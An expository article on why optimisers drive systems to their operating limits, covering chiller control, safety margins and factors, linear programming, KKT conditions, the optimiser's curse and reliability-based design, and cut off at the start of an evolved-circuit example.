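# Why optimisers push systems to the edge of their safety limits, and how engineers hold them back

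## What safety limits and margins are for

An optimiser is any process, human or automated, that searches for options scoring higher on some measure. Examples include a program that tunes a chip, a controller that runs a cooling plant and a company under pressure to cut costs. Optimisers tend to push a system until some limit stops them, and then keep it there. Engineers set limits on temperature, pressure, voltage and load, usually short of the point where harm begins. The distance between the limit and that point is the safety margin. Whether a system can safely run at its limit depends on what the margin has to absorb.

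Process engineers have made use of this pattern. *Self-optimizing control Theory* (Skogestad, 2025) treats holding a plant tightly against the limits that bind at the optimum as an ordinary part of control design. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, see the pattern as a danger. They call it edge instantiation, the hypothesis that the top-scoring solution to a stated goal tends to be an extreme one that the people who set the goal did not intend.

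### A building's chilled water

Many large buildings cool their air with water. Large refrigeration machines called chillers cool the water, and pumps send it to air handlers, where fans blow air across coils of cold pipe. The colder the water, the harder the chillers' compressors work. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *HVAC energy-saving strategies* puts the saving at 2% to 2.5% of compressor power for each degree Fahrenheit of warmer water, and *CCSM Measures for Central Chiller Plants* gives a rule of thumb of 1.7%. That is roughly 3% to 4.5% per degree Celsius. The pumps have to move more water when it is warmer to carry away the same heat. But ASHRAE (2021), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, reports that in analyses of plants in various climates, the chiller savings outweighed the extra pumping.

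So the plant should make its water as warm as the building can tolerate. A common rule for finding that temperature is trim and respond, which ASHRAE (2019) sets out in its guideline on control sequences. ASHRAE (2024) gives these values for one type of plant. The plant starts with the coldest water its chillers can be set to supply. After 15 minutes, the controller starts raising the target temperature by 0.4 °C every 5 minutes. Air handlers that run short of cooling send back requests for colder water. The controller ignores a fixed number of these requests, but for each one beyond that number it also lowers the target by 0.6 °C, up to 1.4 °C at a time. The target never goes above 15.6 °C (60 °F).

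A second addendum, which ASHRAE (2024) approved on the same day, defines the requests. An air handler sends one request when its chilled-water valve is more than 95% open, which means it has almost no extra cooling left. It sends two if its supply air has also been 2 °C too warm for two minutes, and three if the air has been 3 °C too warm.

On a mild day few valves open that far, so the target climbs from 5.5 °C to 15.6 °C in a little over two hours and stays there. On a hot day the requests begin sooner and the target hovers at a lower temperature, with the valves on the most heavily loaded air handlers almost fully open.

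The objective is the quantity to be minimised or maximised, in this case the plant's energy use. A constraint is a condition every acceptable solution must meet, and this plant has at least two: the water target must not exceed 15.6 °C, and the air handlers must be able to keep their air cool enough. The feasible region is the set of water temperatures that meet every constraint, which might run from 5.5 °C to 15.6 °C on the mild day but only to 9 °C on the hot one. A constraint is active when the chosen solution is exactly at its limit, as with the 15.6 °C limit on the mild day and the cooling requirement on the hot one.

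Headroom is the distance between where a system runs now and its operating limit. With water at 9 °C, the plant has 6.6 °C of headroom below the ceiling, but on the hot day it cannot warm the water any further. An engineer who watched only the ceiling would wrongly think it could.

Trim and respond is a very simple optimiser. It contains no model of the building and never calculates energy use, but takes small steps in the direction its designers know uses less energy. It still ends at a limit, for mathematical reasons that have little to do with cooling. Some optima lie away from the limits. Skogestad compares two runners who both want the shortest time. The sprinter runs 100 metres at full power, so the power limit is active, while the marathon runner's best power is below the maximum.

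Running the building's chilled water at its upper limit of 15.6 °C for a whole day is correct and intended, and nothing breaks at 15.7 °C. ASHRAE describes the limit as a typical value and advises a lower one where a chiller does not accept so high a setting, or where some coils could never provide enough cooling with water that warm.

### Operating limit, trip threshold and damage point

Equipment that can break has three important values that people often confuse. The operating limit is the value a system should not exceed in normal use. The trip threshold is the value at which protective equipment disconnects the system or shuts it down. The damage point is the value at which physical harm begins.

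An operating limit may have little to do with safety. *Operating Limits*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, associates these limits mainly with product quality and efficiency, though they may also include the safe limits of the process. American rules for hazardous chemical plants therefore require two documented sets: operating limits, and "safe limits" for what the equipment can safely withstand. According to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, auditors still find plants with only one set and no indication of which it is. Other plants treat their alarm, shutdown and relief-valve settings as the limits, although many of the alarms are there for quality or convenience.

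This confusion can lead an optimiser to run a plant at its trip setting, the point at which it shuts down automatically. Suppose a chemical reactor normally runs between 100 °C and 120 °C, trips at 140 °C and begins to suffer damage at 160 °C. (The normal range is Chemical Processing's example; the other figures are illustrative.) If hotter running raises output, an optimiser with the constraint "at most 120 °C" will settle at 120 °C. If its constraint is the trip setting instead, it will settle at 140 °C, where even a slight disturbance will shut the plant down before the operators can prevent it.

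The two gaps serve different purposes. The one between 120 °C and 140 °C mostly gives operators time to respond to a fault. If a fault makes the temperature climb by 2 °C a minute, and an operator needs six minutes to notice, find the cause and act, the temperature rises by 12 °C in that time. A more reactive batch of feed might double the rate of climb, and the trip would then occur before the operator had finished.

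The 20 °C above the trip threshold has to cover errors in the equipment and in what engineers know about it. The sensor may read 3 °C low, so the trip happens at a true temperature of 143 °C. The contents may heat by another 8 °C after shutdown begins, reaching 151 °C. The vessel may be slightly weaker than the one the manufacturer tested, and years of corrosion may have weakened it further. If these two effects together lower the damage temperature by 7 °C, damage begins at 153 °C. In the slower of the two faults, 30 °C of the 40 °C margin is therefore needed.

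Adding up every worst case is pessimistic, since they seldom coincide. Nuclear regulators prefer to treat instrument errors statistically. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes the setpoint, a fixed value that technicians can check in a test, from the trip point, the value at which the channel actually trips in operation. The trip point equals the measured setpoint plus an unknown error, so it is a random variable. The regulation behind the guide requires a setting at which automatic protection corrects the problem before the plant passes its safety limit. A setting exactly at the safety limit can therefore fail to do this. ISA (2000), a standard from the International Society of Automation, records plants with setpoints equal to the permitted limit and no apparent allowance for uncertainty. In other cases,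 the setpoint was so near the end of the instrument's range that drift carried it out of range, and the trip could no longer work.

### Safety factors

Structural engineers usually express the same kind of reserve as a ratio called the safety factor, which is the largest load a structure can bear without failing divided by the load it has to carry. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which by calculation can bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. If that load is 100 tonnes, the designers calculate for 200. The safety margin is the difference between the two loads, so this bridge has a margin of 100 tonnes.

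The 100 tonnes may already be a cautious figure. In *Accounting for Proof Test Data in a Reliability Based Design Optimization Framework*, Venter and Scotti describe a procedure for aerospace structures in which the designer adds three standard deviations to the mean load before applying the safety factor. A mean of 70 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10 tonnes would give the 100. The designer also sets the permitted stress three standard deviations below the average stress at which test pieces failed. An optimiser then makes the part as light as possible, typically until the calculated stress reaches the permitted stress. The constraint is then active and the factor of 2 is still intact, as the designers intended.

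Hansson, drawing on standard accounts of structural mechanics, lists five things the safety factor is meant to cover: loads higher than foreseen, material worse than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Venter and Scotti add uneven workmanship and the loss of strength over an airframe's life. Engineers can describe some of these with probabilities, but even then they have little data on the extremes. Two statistical distributions may fit the same strength tests equally well yet give very different estimates of how often a very weak piece occurs.

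Errors of theory and unknown mechanisms are harder to account for. Hansson points out that it is difficult to see how a calculation could include an adjustment for the possibility that it is itself wrong. The part of the reserve that covers these errors therefore corresponds to nothing in the model, and an optimiser working from the model treats it as waste.

### Hard and soft limits

An acceptable solution can never break a hard limit, but it can break a soft limit with a penalty. Chemical plants have soft limits in this sense. Ogle and Walters (2021), in *Writing in the Margins*, observe that processes occasionally stray beyond their normal operating limits, and that staff need to know where the facility can tolerate this for a time.

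The chilled-water plant has both kinds of limit. The controller cannot set a target water temperature above 15.6 °C. This is a hard limit on the target, but the water itself can still reach 20 °C if a chiller fails. The air handlers' need for cooling is a softer limit, because the controller ignores some of their requests. ASHRAE suggests ignoring a number of requests equal to 10% of the zones or systems served, and none for critical ones. With forty air handlers, the controller ignores four requests. If a single air handler's air is 3 °C too warm, it sends only three, so the controller keeps warming the water. This saves energy but leaves some occupants uncomfortable, which may be a reasonable trade-off in an office.

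In a mathematical optimiser, a soft limit is usually a penalty: each degree beyond the limit adds a fixed amount to the cost. Suppose each degree of warmer water saves $30 a day. The optimiser stays within the limit if the penalty is $50 per degree, but exceeds it if the penalty is $20. If the price of electricity doubles, the saving rises to $60 and the optimiser exceeds the limit even with the $50 penalty, although nobody decided to relax it. Soft limits suit harms that people can price and reverse, such as a stuffy room, but designers want a hard limit to prevent harms such as a ruptured vessel.

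### When a limit is the right place to run

Running a system at its operating limit uses up headroom but nominally leaves the safety margin untouched. However, whoever chose the margin may have assumed that the system would reach the limit only occasionally. An optimiser can keep it there all day, which leaves far more time for wear or chance events to cause a failure. Whether it is right to run at the limit therefore depends on whether doing so consumes margin that the system needed for something the optimiser does not model.

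ASHRAE (2017) concluded that warmer chilled water does not leave buildings humid if the controller responds to the valves on the cooling coils. Designers had worried that it would, because cold coils also dry the air. If a valve is fully open and the air is still too warm, the controller makes the water colder, and air that leaves the coil at the right temperature is also dry enough. This holds only to the extent that the controller acts on the coils' requests for colder water. Older controllers also save energy by warming the water, but they choose its temperature from the outdoor temperature alone, without a measurement that reflects what the building needs. If the designer sets them to warm the water too much, the coils can't cool the air enough and the building can become humid.

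Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. An optimiser working from that analysis would remove the lifeboats. Hansson argues that a good engineer should keep them, because the analysis may be wrong, and not having lifeboats would then be disastrous.

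Any analysis may be wrong, so this argument alone would justify a margin of any size. But engineers do reduce margins, often rightly. Venter and Scotti note that safety factors for airframes have typically come down as knowledge improved and materials and processes became more consistent. They propose going further by having the manufacturer test every component under load before it enters service. The weakest components then never fly, and the designer can make the part lighter for the same calculated probability of failure, because the test has removed an uncertainty that the extra weight was there to cover. This weight saving depends on the assumption, which Venter and Scotti call critical, that the test does not damage the components that pass it.

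## Why the best solution usually lies on a limit

A trim-and-respond controller keeps warming the chilled water until something stops it, because its designers expect every extra degree to save energy. Any objective that keeps improving in one direction has the same effect. When a system has headroom, an optimiser can move it a little either way, and if a small move improves the objective, the starting point was not the best one. A point inside the feasible region can therefore be the best only if the objective is level there in every direction, like the ground at the top of a hill. An objective that keeps rising along even one variable is never level, so its highest feasible value must lie on a limit.

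This argument does not depend on how the optimiser searches. Nor does it tell an engineer which limit will be active, or how many.

### Corners in linear programming

Linear programming deals with problems in which each extra unit of a variable always adds the same amount to the objective and to each constraint. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* gives the example of a furniture company that earns three times as much on an armoire, and twice as much on a bed, as on a chair. The company can make at most 50 items a month, including at most 20 armoires, and a shortage of special wood keeps chairs below 24.

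The best plan is 20 armoires, 30 beds and no chairs, which earns 120 times the profit on one chair. Three constraints are active: the limit on armoires, the limit on the total, and the minimum of zero chairs. Together they fix all three variables, so the plan is a corner of the feasible region.

Some corner always does at least as well as every other plan. UBC's *What is a corner point?*, a set of lecture slides, proves this by "wiggling" a solution. Take a plan that is not a corner, such as 10 armoires, 40 beds and no chairs. Only two constraints are active, so the company can swap beds for armoires, or armoires for beds, without breaking either. Each swap changes the profit by a fixed amount. If swapping one way loses money, swapping the other way makes money, and the company should continue until it meets a new limit, here at 20 armoires. If the swaps don't change the profit, the company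 can still continue to the next limit without losing anything. Either way it gains an active constraint, and it can repeat the process until it reaches a corner.

The theorem guarantees an optimal corner if the feasible region is bounded and contains at least one solution, but other points may also be optimal. If beds and armoires earned the same, the plan with 10 armoires would be as good as the one with 20. Even tied plans lie on the boundary. Morrison states in *Linear programming* that a linear objective cannot reach its maximum in the interior unless it is constant.

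Chemical plants are not linear, but their most profitable steady state still generally lies where several constraints meet, according to Soliman, Swartz and Baker (2008) in *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, although disturbances force operators to run some distance inside those limits.

### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

When objectives and constraints curve, the optimum may lie partway along an edge or on a curved surface instead of at a corner. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions describe such optima. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951, and mathematicians later found them in a master's thesis that William Karush had written in 1939. Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, states them for minimisation. For an optimiser that maximises an objective F(x), with each constraint written as gⱼ(x) ≤ 0, they become:

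∇F(x) = λ₁∇g₁(x) + λ₂∇g₂(x) + …

λⱼ ≥ 0 for every constraint j

λⱼ · gⱼ(x) = 0 for every constraint j

Here ∇F is the direction in which the objective rises fastest, and ∇gⱼ points straight out of the feasible region through limit j. The first two lines require ∇F to be a combination of these outward directions. If part of ∇F ran along the boundary or back into the region, the optimiser could follow that part and do better.

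The third line is called complementary slackness. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either the constraint is active (gⱼ = 0) or its multiplier λⱼ is zero. Small changes to a limit with room to spare therefore don't affect the solution. If every multiplier is zero, the first line becomes ∇F = 0, the condition that holds at an interior optimum.

Each λⱼ is a Lagrange multiplier, the amount the objective would gain from relaxing that constraint by one unit. Economists call it a shadow price. It is a rate, so it holds only for small changes. According to mtuann's *Constrained Optimization, KKT, and Lagrangians*, moving a limit by a small amount δ changes the best achievable value by about λδ. Capacity for a 51st item would add 2 units of profit for the furniture company, because it would make another bed. Being allowed to make a 21st armoire would add 1, because the company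 would make it in place of a bed. More wood for chairs would add no profit.

The best solution does not always satisfy the conditions. In an example from Farina, the feasible region narrows to a sharp point, with the best solution at its tip. The gradients of the two active limits there point straight up and straight down while the objective improves sideways, so no set of multipliers satisfies the first line. The optimum is still on the boundary, but there are no multipliers to show how much relaxing each limit would improve the objective. A solution can also satisfy the conditions without being the best one, unless the objective and constraints have suitable shapes (convex ones, when the problem is written as a minimisation).

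### A processor with two limits

In an invented example, a processor runs at 4V GHz, where V is the supply voltage, and its temperature is 30 + 20V³ °C. The voltage is cubed because a chip's power grows roughly with its frequency times the square of its voltage. The goal is to maximise the frequency without exceeding 1.4 V or 80 °C.

For this chip the first condition reads

4 = 60V² · λ(temperature) + λ(voltage)

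If neither limit were active, both multipliers would be zero and the equation would become 4 = 0. So at least one limit must be active. If the voltage limit were active, the chip would run at 1.4 V and reach 84.9 °C, which exceeds the 80 °C limit. The temperature limit must therefore be active instead. Setting 30 + 20V³ equal to 80 gives V³ = 2.5, so the optimum is 1.357 V and 5.43 GHz.

The voltage is still 0.043 V below its limit, so that limit's multiplier is zero. The temperature limit's multiplier is 4 ÷ (60 × 1.357²), or 0.036 GHz per degree, so raising the limit by one degree would add about 36 MHz.

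That figure is the speed lost for each degree of safety margin. An engineer who wanted to keep the chip 5 °C below its limit would give up 187 MHz, about 3.5% of its speed. It is also the speed gained for each degree of headroom used, which is why the optimiser uses all the headroom available. If someone raises the temperature limit to 81 °C, the chip will run at 81 °C. Its temperature will keep rising with the limit up to 84.9 °C, where the voltage limit becomes active and raising the temperature limit further adds no speed.

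If better cooling leaves room below both the temperature and voltage limits, the optimiser raises the voltage until the chip reaches one of them. Suppose a larger heat sink changes the temperature formula to 30 + 16V³. At 1.357 V the chip would run at 70 °C, but the optimiser raises the voltage to the 1.4 V limit, where the frequency is 5.6 GHz and the temperature is 73.9 °C, 6.1 °C below its limit. Raising the temperature limit would no longer increase the frequency, while raising the voltage limit by 0.01 V would add 40 MHz.

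Both results are correct if the chip's makers chose 80 °C and 1.4 V as values it can sustain for its whole life, but not if they meant either figure for short peaks. The results are also wrong if the formula underestimates the temperature, because the optimum leaves no margin for that error.

### How different searches reach the boundary

The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s for the US Air Force, visits only corners. It starts at one corner and follows an edge that improves the objective to the next. For the furniture company, it could start with no production, move to 20 armoires, and then add 30 beds. Moving along any edge from there would lower the profit, so the method stops.

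Gradient methods can start at any point and take steps in the direction that improves the objective fastest. With the original cooling, a search that started at 1.00 V and rose in steps of 0.05 V would reach 1.35 V at 79.2 °C. The next step, to 1.40 V, would exceed the temperature limit. A common remedy is to move any such point back to the nearest feasible one, here 1.357 V. Every later step would exceed the limit again, and the same correction would return the search to 1.357 V.

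Evolutionary search varies and combines a population of candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. Most versions subtract a penalty from the scores of candidates that break a constraint. If the objective improves towards a limit and the penalty is large enough, the survivors gather just inside the limit. Schoenauer and Michalewicz, in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility*, argue that such methods often do badly because they cannot search the boundary precisely, and propose searching only the boundary. One of their test problems has 20 variables whose product must be at least 0.75. Their program multiplies one variable by a random factor and divides another by the same factor, so the product stays at exactly 0.75.

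In every run, the method reached a score of 0.80 within 4,000 generations of 30 candidates. An earlier evolutionary program that used penalties had reached about 0.76 after 20,000 evaluations. The two were allowed different numbers of evaluations, since 4,000 generations of 30 could mean as many as 120,000. The method also works only if its user knows which constraint is active, because a search confined to the boundary cannot find an optimum in the interior.

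### Running at an extreme or along a limit

Many controllers choose a schedule, such as the current into a battery from minute to minute, instead of a single setting. When the aim is to finish as soon as possible, leaving capacity unused at any moment tends to cause delay. *Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrators Systems with Full State Constraints* (2023) proves that, for a family of idealised machines, the fastest schedule uses full input in one direction or the other, or no input while some quantity sits at its limit. For example, a lift with limits on its acceleration and speed would accelerate as hard as it can, cruise at top speed and then brake as hard as it can.

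Battery chargers commonly use constant-current, constant-voltage charging. The charger applies the maximum current until the cell reaches its maximum voltage, then lowers the current just enough to hold the voltage at that limit until charging is complete. Shi, Sass and colleagues (2025) call such schedules "bang-ride" in *Bang-Ride Optimal Control*. The input is either at its own maximum or minimum (bang) or at whatever value holds the system at another limit (ride).

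A charger can do this without solving an optimisation problem. *When are selector control strategies optimal for constrained monotone systems?* (Taghavian, Drummond and Johansson, 2023) describes a simpler arrangement that is common in industry. A separate controller for each limit works out the largest input that limit allows, and a device called a selector passes on the smallest of these values, so at least one limit is always active.

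Mannattil and Mahadevan (2026), in *Optimizing diffusion-limited transport, with applications to electrochemical systems*, calculated how much faster a lithium-ion cell can charge when the current is varied to follow a limit. Charging drives lithium into the surface of the graphite electrode faster than it can spread inwards. If the surface saturates, metallic lithium may form there, which reduces the cell's capacity and can be dangerous. The best constant current reaches the saturation limit only at the end of the charge, so it leaves room for a higher current before then. The best variable schedule starts at the maximum current, reaches the limit early and then follows it. Using data for a commercial Sony cell, they found that the best constant current took about 1.1 hours and the variable schedule took up to 38% less time.

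The full 38% would require unlimited current at the start. The model also leaves out heat, reaction rates and degradation, any of which might impose a tighter limit in a real cell. Following the saturation limit is therefore the right schedule only if the charger also enforces the other limits.

Pushing as hard as the limits allow is not always best, even in simple systems. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two quantities grow with the input, and the goal is to maximise the first by a fixed time. A constraint caps the input multiplied by the sum of the two quantities. Only the first quantity decays by itself. Full input from the start builds up the second quantity, which permanently reduces the input the controller can use later, while the early gains in the first quantity fade. With this schedule, the first quantity ends at 0.34. The best schedule holds the input at its minimum for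 a time, then raises it, and the first quantity ends at 0.94.

During that wait, the best schedule is still on a limit, but the lower one. Shi and colleagues show that the maximum permitted input is the best choice if, among other conditions, a larger input now does not tighten the constraints later. Batteries may not meet this condition, because a cell that has taken in more charge is closer to its voltage limit.

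### The volume argument

High-dimensional geometry seems to give a quicker argument for the same conclusion. The volume of a ball in n dimensions grows with the nth power of its radius, so the outer 5% of the radius contains 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the volume. That is 9.75% for a two-dimensional disc and 99.4% for a 100-dimensional ball. Nearly all feasible designs with 100 adjustable settings would therefore seem to lie close to a limit.

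This describes designs picked at random, which is not how optimisers choose them. If the objective peaks at the centre of the ball, a competent optimiser will go there, however little volume the centre contains. The same geometry can even support the opposite conclusion. A commenter on *Natural optima occur in the middle* (Cook, 2015), a post on a mathematician's blog, argues half-jokingly that a boundary has fewer dimensions than the region it encloses and therefore no volume, so a function chosen at random should almost always peak inside.

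A design can also be near the boundary without being extreme in most respects. If each of 100 settings varies independently between −1 and 1, a random design has a 99.4% chance of having at least one setting in the outer 5% of its range, but on average only five settings are that close to a limit.

The number of settings also matters, because an optimum inside the limits needs the objective to be level in every direction. With 100 settings, a single one for which more is always better is enough to push the solution to a limit, even if the designer has included an opposing penalty for the other 99.

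### Optima in the middle

Some objectives get worse when a setting moves too far in either direction. The marathon runner loses time by running too gently or starting too hard. Electrical power transfer is a standard engineering example, which University of Victoria course slides mention. A device with a resistance of 1 ohm receives 36 watts from a 12-volt source whose internal resistance is also 1 ohm. If the device's resistance is a quarter of an ohm, it receives only 23 watts, because the source wastes most of the power internally. At 4 ohms it again receives 23 watts, because too little current flows.

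A peak of this kind is the best choice only if it lies within the limits. The peak here is at 1 ohm, where the current is 6 amperes. If the source can safely supply only 4 amperes, the device's resistance must be at least 2 ohms. The best choice is then exactly 2 ohms, where the device receives 32 watts and the current limit is active.

The best solution may be more likely to lie on a physical limit than on one that people impose. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, studied problems in which nobody knows the limits in advance and a design beyond them fails. In every real-world benchmark problem they analysed, the best design lay on the boundary. They explain that engineers usually discover such limits by pushing for better performance, for example by removing material from an aircraft wing until it breaks.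 They note that the optimum may lie inside the limits when a user has set them artificially.

### Whether to distrust an extreme optimum

Akin, an engineering professor at the University of Maryland, takes the opposite view in *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design*, a list of maxims he wrote for his students. In the eighth law, he says that natural optima are almost always somewhere in the middle and advises, "Distrust assertions that the optimum is at an extreme point."

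Cook observes that linear programming contradicts this, since its optima are at corners. But nature is only approximately linear, and only over some range. Towards the extremes, drawbacks that were too small to notice may grow steeply. A solution at a corner may therefore be a sign that the model has left out such a drawback. Another comment under the post quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's rule for choosing gears, which is to take them from the middle of the catalogue. A designer who looked only at the gear ratio would miss that gears with very many teeth are hard to make and those with very few break easily.

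The examples on both sides are selective. Specialists in constrained optimisation look for problems in which the constraints matter. A reader of Cook's post suggests that everyone else has the opposite bias, because people do not think of a task as an optimisation problem when the answer is obviously "as much as the limit allows". Akin's own thirteenth law is that there is no justification for making anything better than its requirements dictate. Another reader notes that following this law means meeting the requirements exactly, which puts the design on a limit.

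An engineer can use the multiplier to check Akin's suspicion. With its original cooling, the processor gains 36 MHz from the last degree below 80 °C. A drawback that the model omits would move the optimum only if, at 80 °C, it grew by the equivalent of more than 36 MHz per degree. Suppose that heavy use wears the chip out, and that its owner would give up 0.1V⁸ GHz of speed to avoid the wear. The last degree then adds wear equivalent to losing 61 MHz, which outweighs the 36 MHz gain. Maximising 4V − 0.1V⁸ instead of 4V moves the optimum to 1.26 V, 5.03 GHz and 70 °C, well inside both limits. The original answer was at an extreme because the objective was incomplete, which is also the concern behind edge instantiation. If the wear mattered a tenth as much to the owner, the last degree would add the equivalent of only 6 MHz, and the optimum would stay at 80 °C.

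## Why designs at a limit fail more often than predicted

When a model places a design exactly on a limit, ordinary errors put the real design over that limit about half the time, even if the objective leaves nothing out. Searching through many candidates raises this share, because the search favours designs whose danger the model underestimates. In some structures, removing spare material also removes the strength needed to tolerate small flaws.

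### Errors around an active limit

Suppose a model predicts that a design will run at 80 °C, exactly its limit, as with the processor in the previous section. If the prediction is as likely to be too low as too high, there is a 50% chance that the true temperature exceeds 80 °C. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so a more accurate model makes the excess smaller but no less likely. If the errors are normally distributed, designs that exceed the limit do so by an average of 0.8 standard deviations. That is 2.4 °C if the standard deviation is 3 °C, and 0.24 °C if it is 0.3 °C.

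The meaning of "half the time" depends on where the error comes from. If it comes from the weather, every unit is too hot on about half of all days. If it comes from uneven manufacturing, half the units are always too hot. If it comes from a mistake in the model, either all the units are too hot or none are, and the engineer doesn't know which.

Each additional active limit gives the design another way to fail. If errors are independent and the design has a 50% chance of breaking each limit, it breaks at least one of two limits 75% of the time, and at least one of five 97% of the time. If the same error pushes the design over two limits together, the chance of failure stays at 50%. If an error that eases one limit always tightens the other, the design breaks one of them practically every time.

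Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, tested an optimised design for a pair of telecommunication satellites that share a launch. The optimiser maximised the number of years for which the first satellite could hold its position. It reached 20.43 years with the design exactly at two limits, one on the time the satellite could take to climb to its final orbit on its electric thrusters and one on its propellant. They then simulated the design with random errors in 18 quantities, such as thruster efficiency and the accuracy of the propellant gauge. The climb took too long in 50.45% of the simulations, and the satellite needed too much propellant in 50.30%. The limits with headroom, including the one on launch mass, had failure rates of 0.0%.

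The errors were small, with standard deviations of 1.3% and 1.4% of the two limited quantities. They were also nearly independent, because thruster performance during the climb explains almost all the variation in climb time but only about 2% of the variation in propellant use. The design would therefore break at least one limit about 75% of the time. Tightening both limits by two standard deviations cut the chance of breaking each one to below 2%, but shortened the satellite's life by about eight months.

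*Reliability-based Design*, an online tutorial from Computational Design Lab, gives an example of an optimum that lies on two limits. Random variation in two design variables leaves the design within one limit 49.3% of the time and within the other 49.8%, slightly less than half because the limits are curved. Variation that breaks one limit also tends to break the other, so the design breaks at least one a little over 60% of the time, instead of the 75% expected if the two were independent.

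Specialists in reliability-based design, the branch of engineering that deals with this problem, regard it as a routine result of optimisation. Agarwal, Gano and colleagues, in *Homotopy methods for constraint relaxation in unilevel reliability based design optimization*, write that designs optimised without allowing for uncertainty usually have a high probability of failure, particularly if the limits they reach represent critical failures such as excessive stress. Their method requires a stated probability of meeting those critical limits and lets the design break softer ones, such as limits on cost, in exchange for reliability.

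Exceeding an operating limit half the time may be harmless if the safety margin is large enough. A design that averages 2.4 °C over an 80 °C limit is safe if damage begins at 100 °C, but faulty if damage begins at 81 °C.

Agarwal and colleagues consider random variation in dimensions, materials and operating conditions, but assume that the model itself is nearly right. Errors in the model can do more damage, because an optimiser compares many candidates and the errors influence which one it picks.

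### The optimiser's curse

Estimates can be right on average and still be too high for the option that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In a simple example, they consider three alternatives that are all worth zero, where each estimate has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Anyone who picks the alternative with the highest estimate will expect a value of 0.85 on average but get zero, because the highest estimate usually has a positive error.

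For the same reason, the winner of an auction has often overpaid. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. The disappointment is smaller when one alternative is clearly better than the rest, because it then tends to be chosen for being better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some erroneous numbers in the original paper, but this result remained.

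The curse applies to constraints too. Suppose the temperature limit is 80 °C, and an engineer has 100 candidate designs that would all actually run at 86 °C. The engineer estimates each design's temperature with a standard error of 3 °C. A candidate looks safe only if its estimate is at least 6 °C, or two standard errors, too low, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that none of the 100 looks safe is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. So there is about a 90% chance that at least one looks safe, and an engineer who chooses it gets a design that runs 6 °C over the limit.

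The estimates are unbiased and correctly reject 97.7% of the candidates on average, but the chance of at least one false pass grows with the number of candidates. It is 21% with 10 candidates and practically 100% with 1,000.

The optimiser may pick an unsafe design even when the set includes safe ones. Suppose five of the 100 candidates would run at 77 °C and the other 95 at 86 °C, and that the hotter designs are faster. The optimiser picks the fastest candidate that looks safe. On average, about four of the five safe designs look safe, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of the hot designs does too, in which case the optimiser picks a hot one.

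These figures assume independent errors. If one faulty sensor shifted all 100 estimates by the same amount, the chance of a false pass would stay at 2.3%. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 °C lowers the chance for 100 designs at 86 °C from 90% to 0.3%. But if the optimiser can also try 100 designs at 83 °C, which is two of the smaller standard errors above the limit, the chance returns to 90%. In that case, better estimates reduce how far the chosen design exceeds the limit, but not how often it does so.

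### Margins set from typical errors

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a margin set to cover 90% of a model's errors at randomly chosen points guarantees nothing about the design an optimiser selects. The proof uses a problem with two settings, each between 0 and 1, whose sum must not exceed 1. The model leaves out the first setting and requires only that the second not exceed 1, so its error equals the first setting. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of random points and lowers the limit on the second setting to 0.1. An optimiser that maximises both settings will choose 1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1 and so break the true limit every time.

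This problem is contrived, but Thind and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations of two chemical plants and the water network of Hanoi. In each system, a statistical model replaced a slow simulator and predicted whether a design would meet a requirement, such as a minimum water pressure at every junction. In each of five runs, the optimiser solved 200 problems with different objectives. Without a margin, its solutions broke the true limit 48.8% of the time in the first plant, 36.6% in the second and 50.7% in the water network. A margin meant to cover 90% of random points did cover 89% to 94% of them, but only reduced these rates to 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%.

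The optimiser's solutions often lie at the edge of what the model allows, so they might fail simply because the model is poor there. To check this, Thind and colleagues compared the solutions for the two plants with random points equally close to the edge. In almost every run, the margin covered a larger share of the random points than of the optimiser's solutions, by 12 to 70 percentage points. In the worst run, it covered only 17% of the optimiser's solutions. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimiser away from the edge, coverage of its solutions rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

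Raising the target from 90% to 99% of random points made the margin large enough to cover the solutions chosen with one type of model, but it also made the objective 20% to 26% worse. With the other type, the margin was still too small.

Checking the model against fresh data does not always reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, well calibrated, and fitted and evaluated on separate data. The model's top-ranked option has a predicted result about as good as the true best, but its actual result is zero. The optimiser finds this option in a region with little data, where the model's large errors barely affect its average accuracy.

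The curse does little harm when the engineer compares only a few options, or when someone measures the real temperature of the chosen design before relying on it. In the example with 100 hot candidates, the chosen design would pass a second, independent estimate only 2.3% of the time. It would pass again if the engineer repeated the calculation with the same faulty model.

### An evolved circuit

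Testing every candidate on real hardware removes the model's errors, but the chosen design may still depend on conditions that held only during the tests. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) describes using evolutionary search to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 of the chip's cells, with no clock or outside components to time the signal. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals the circuit had to measure, and many people thought the task impossible.

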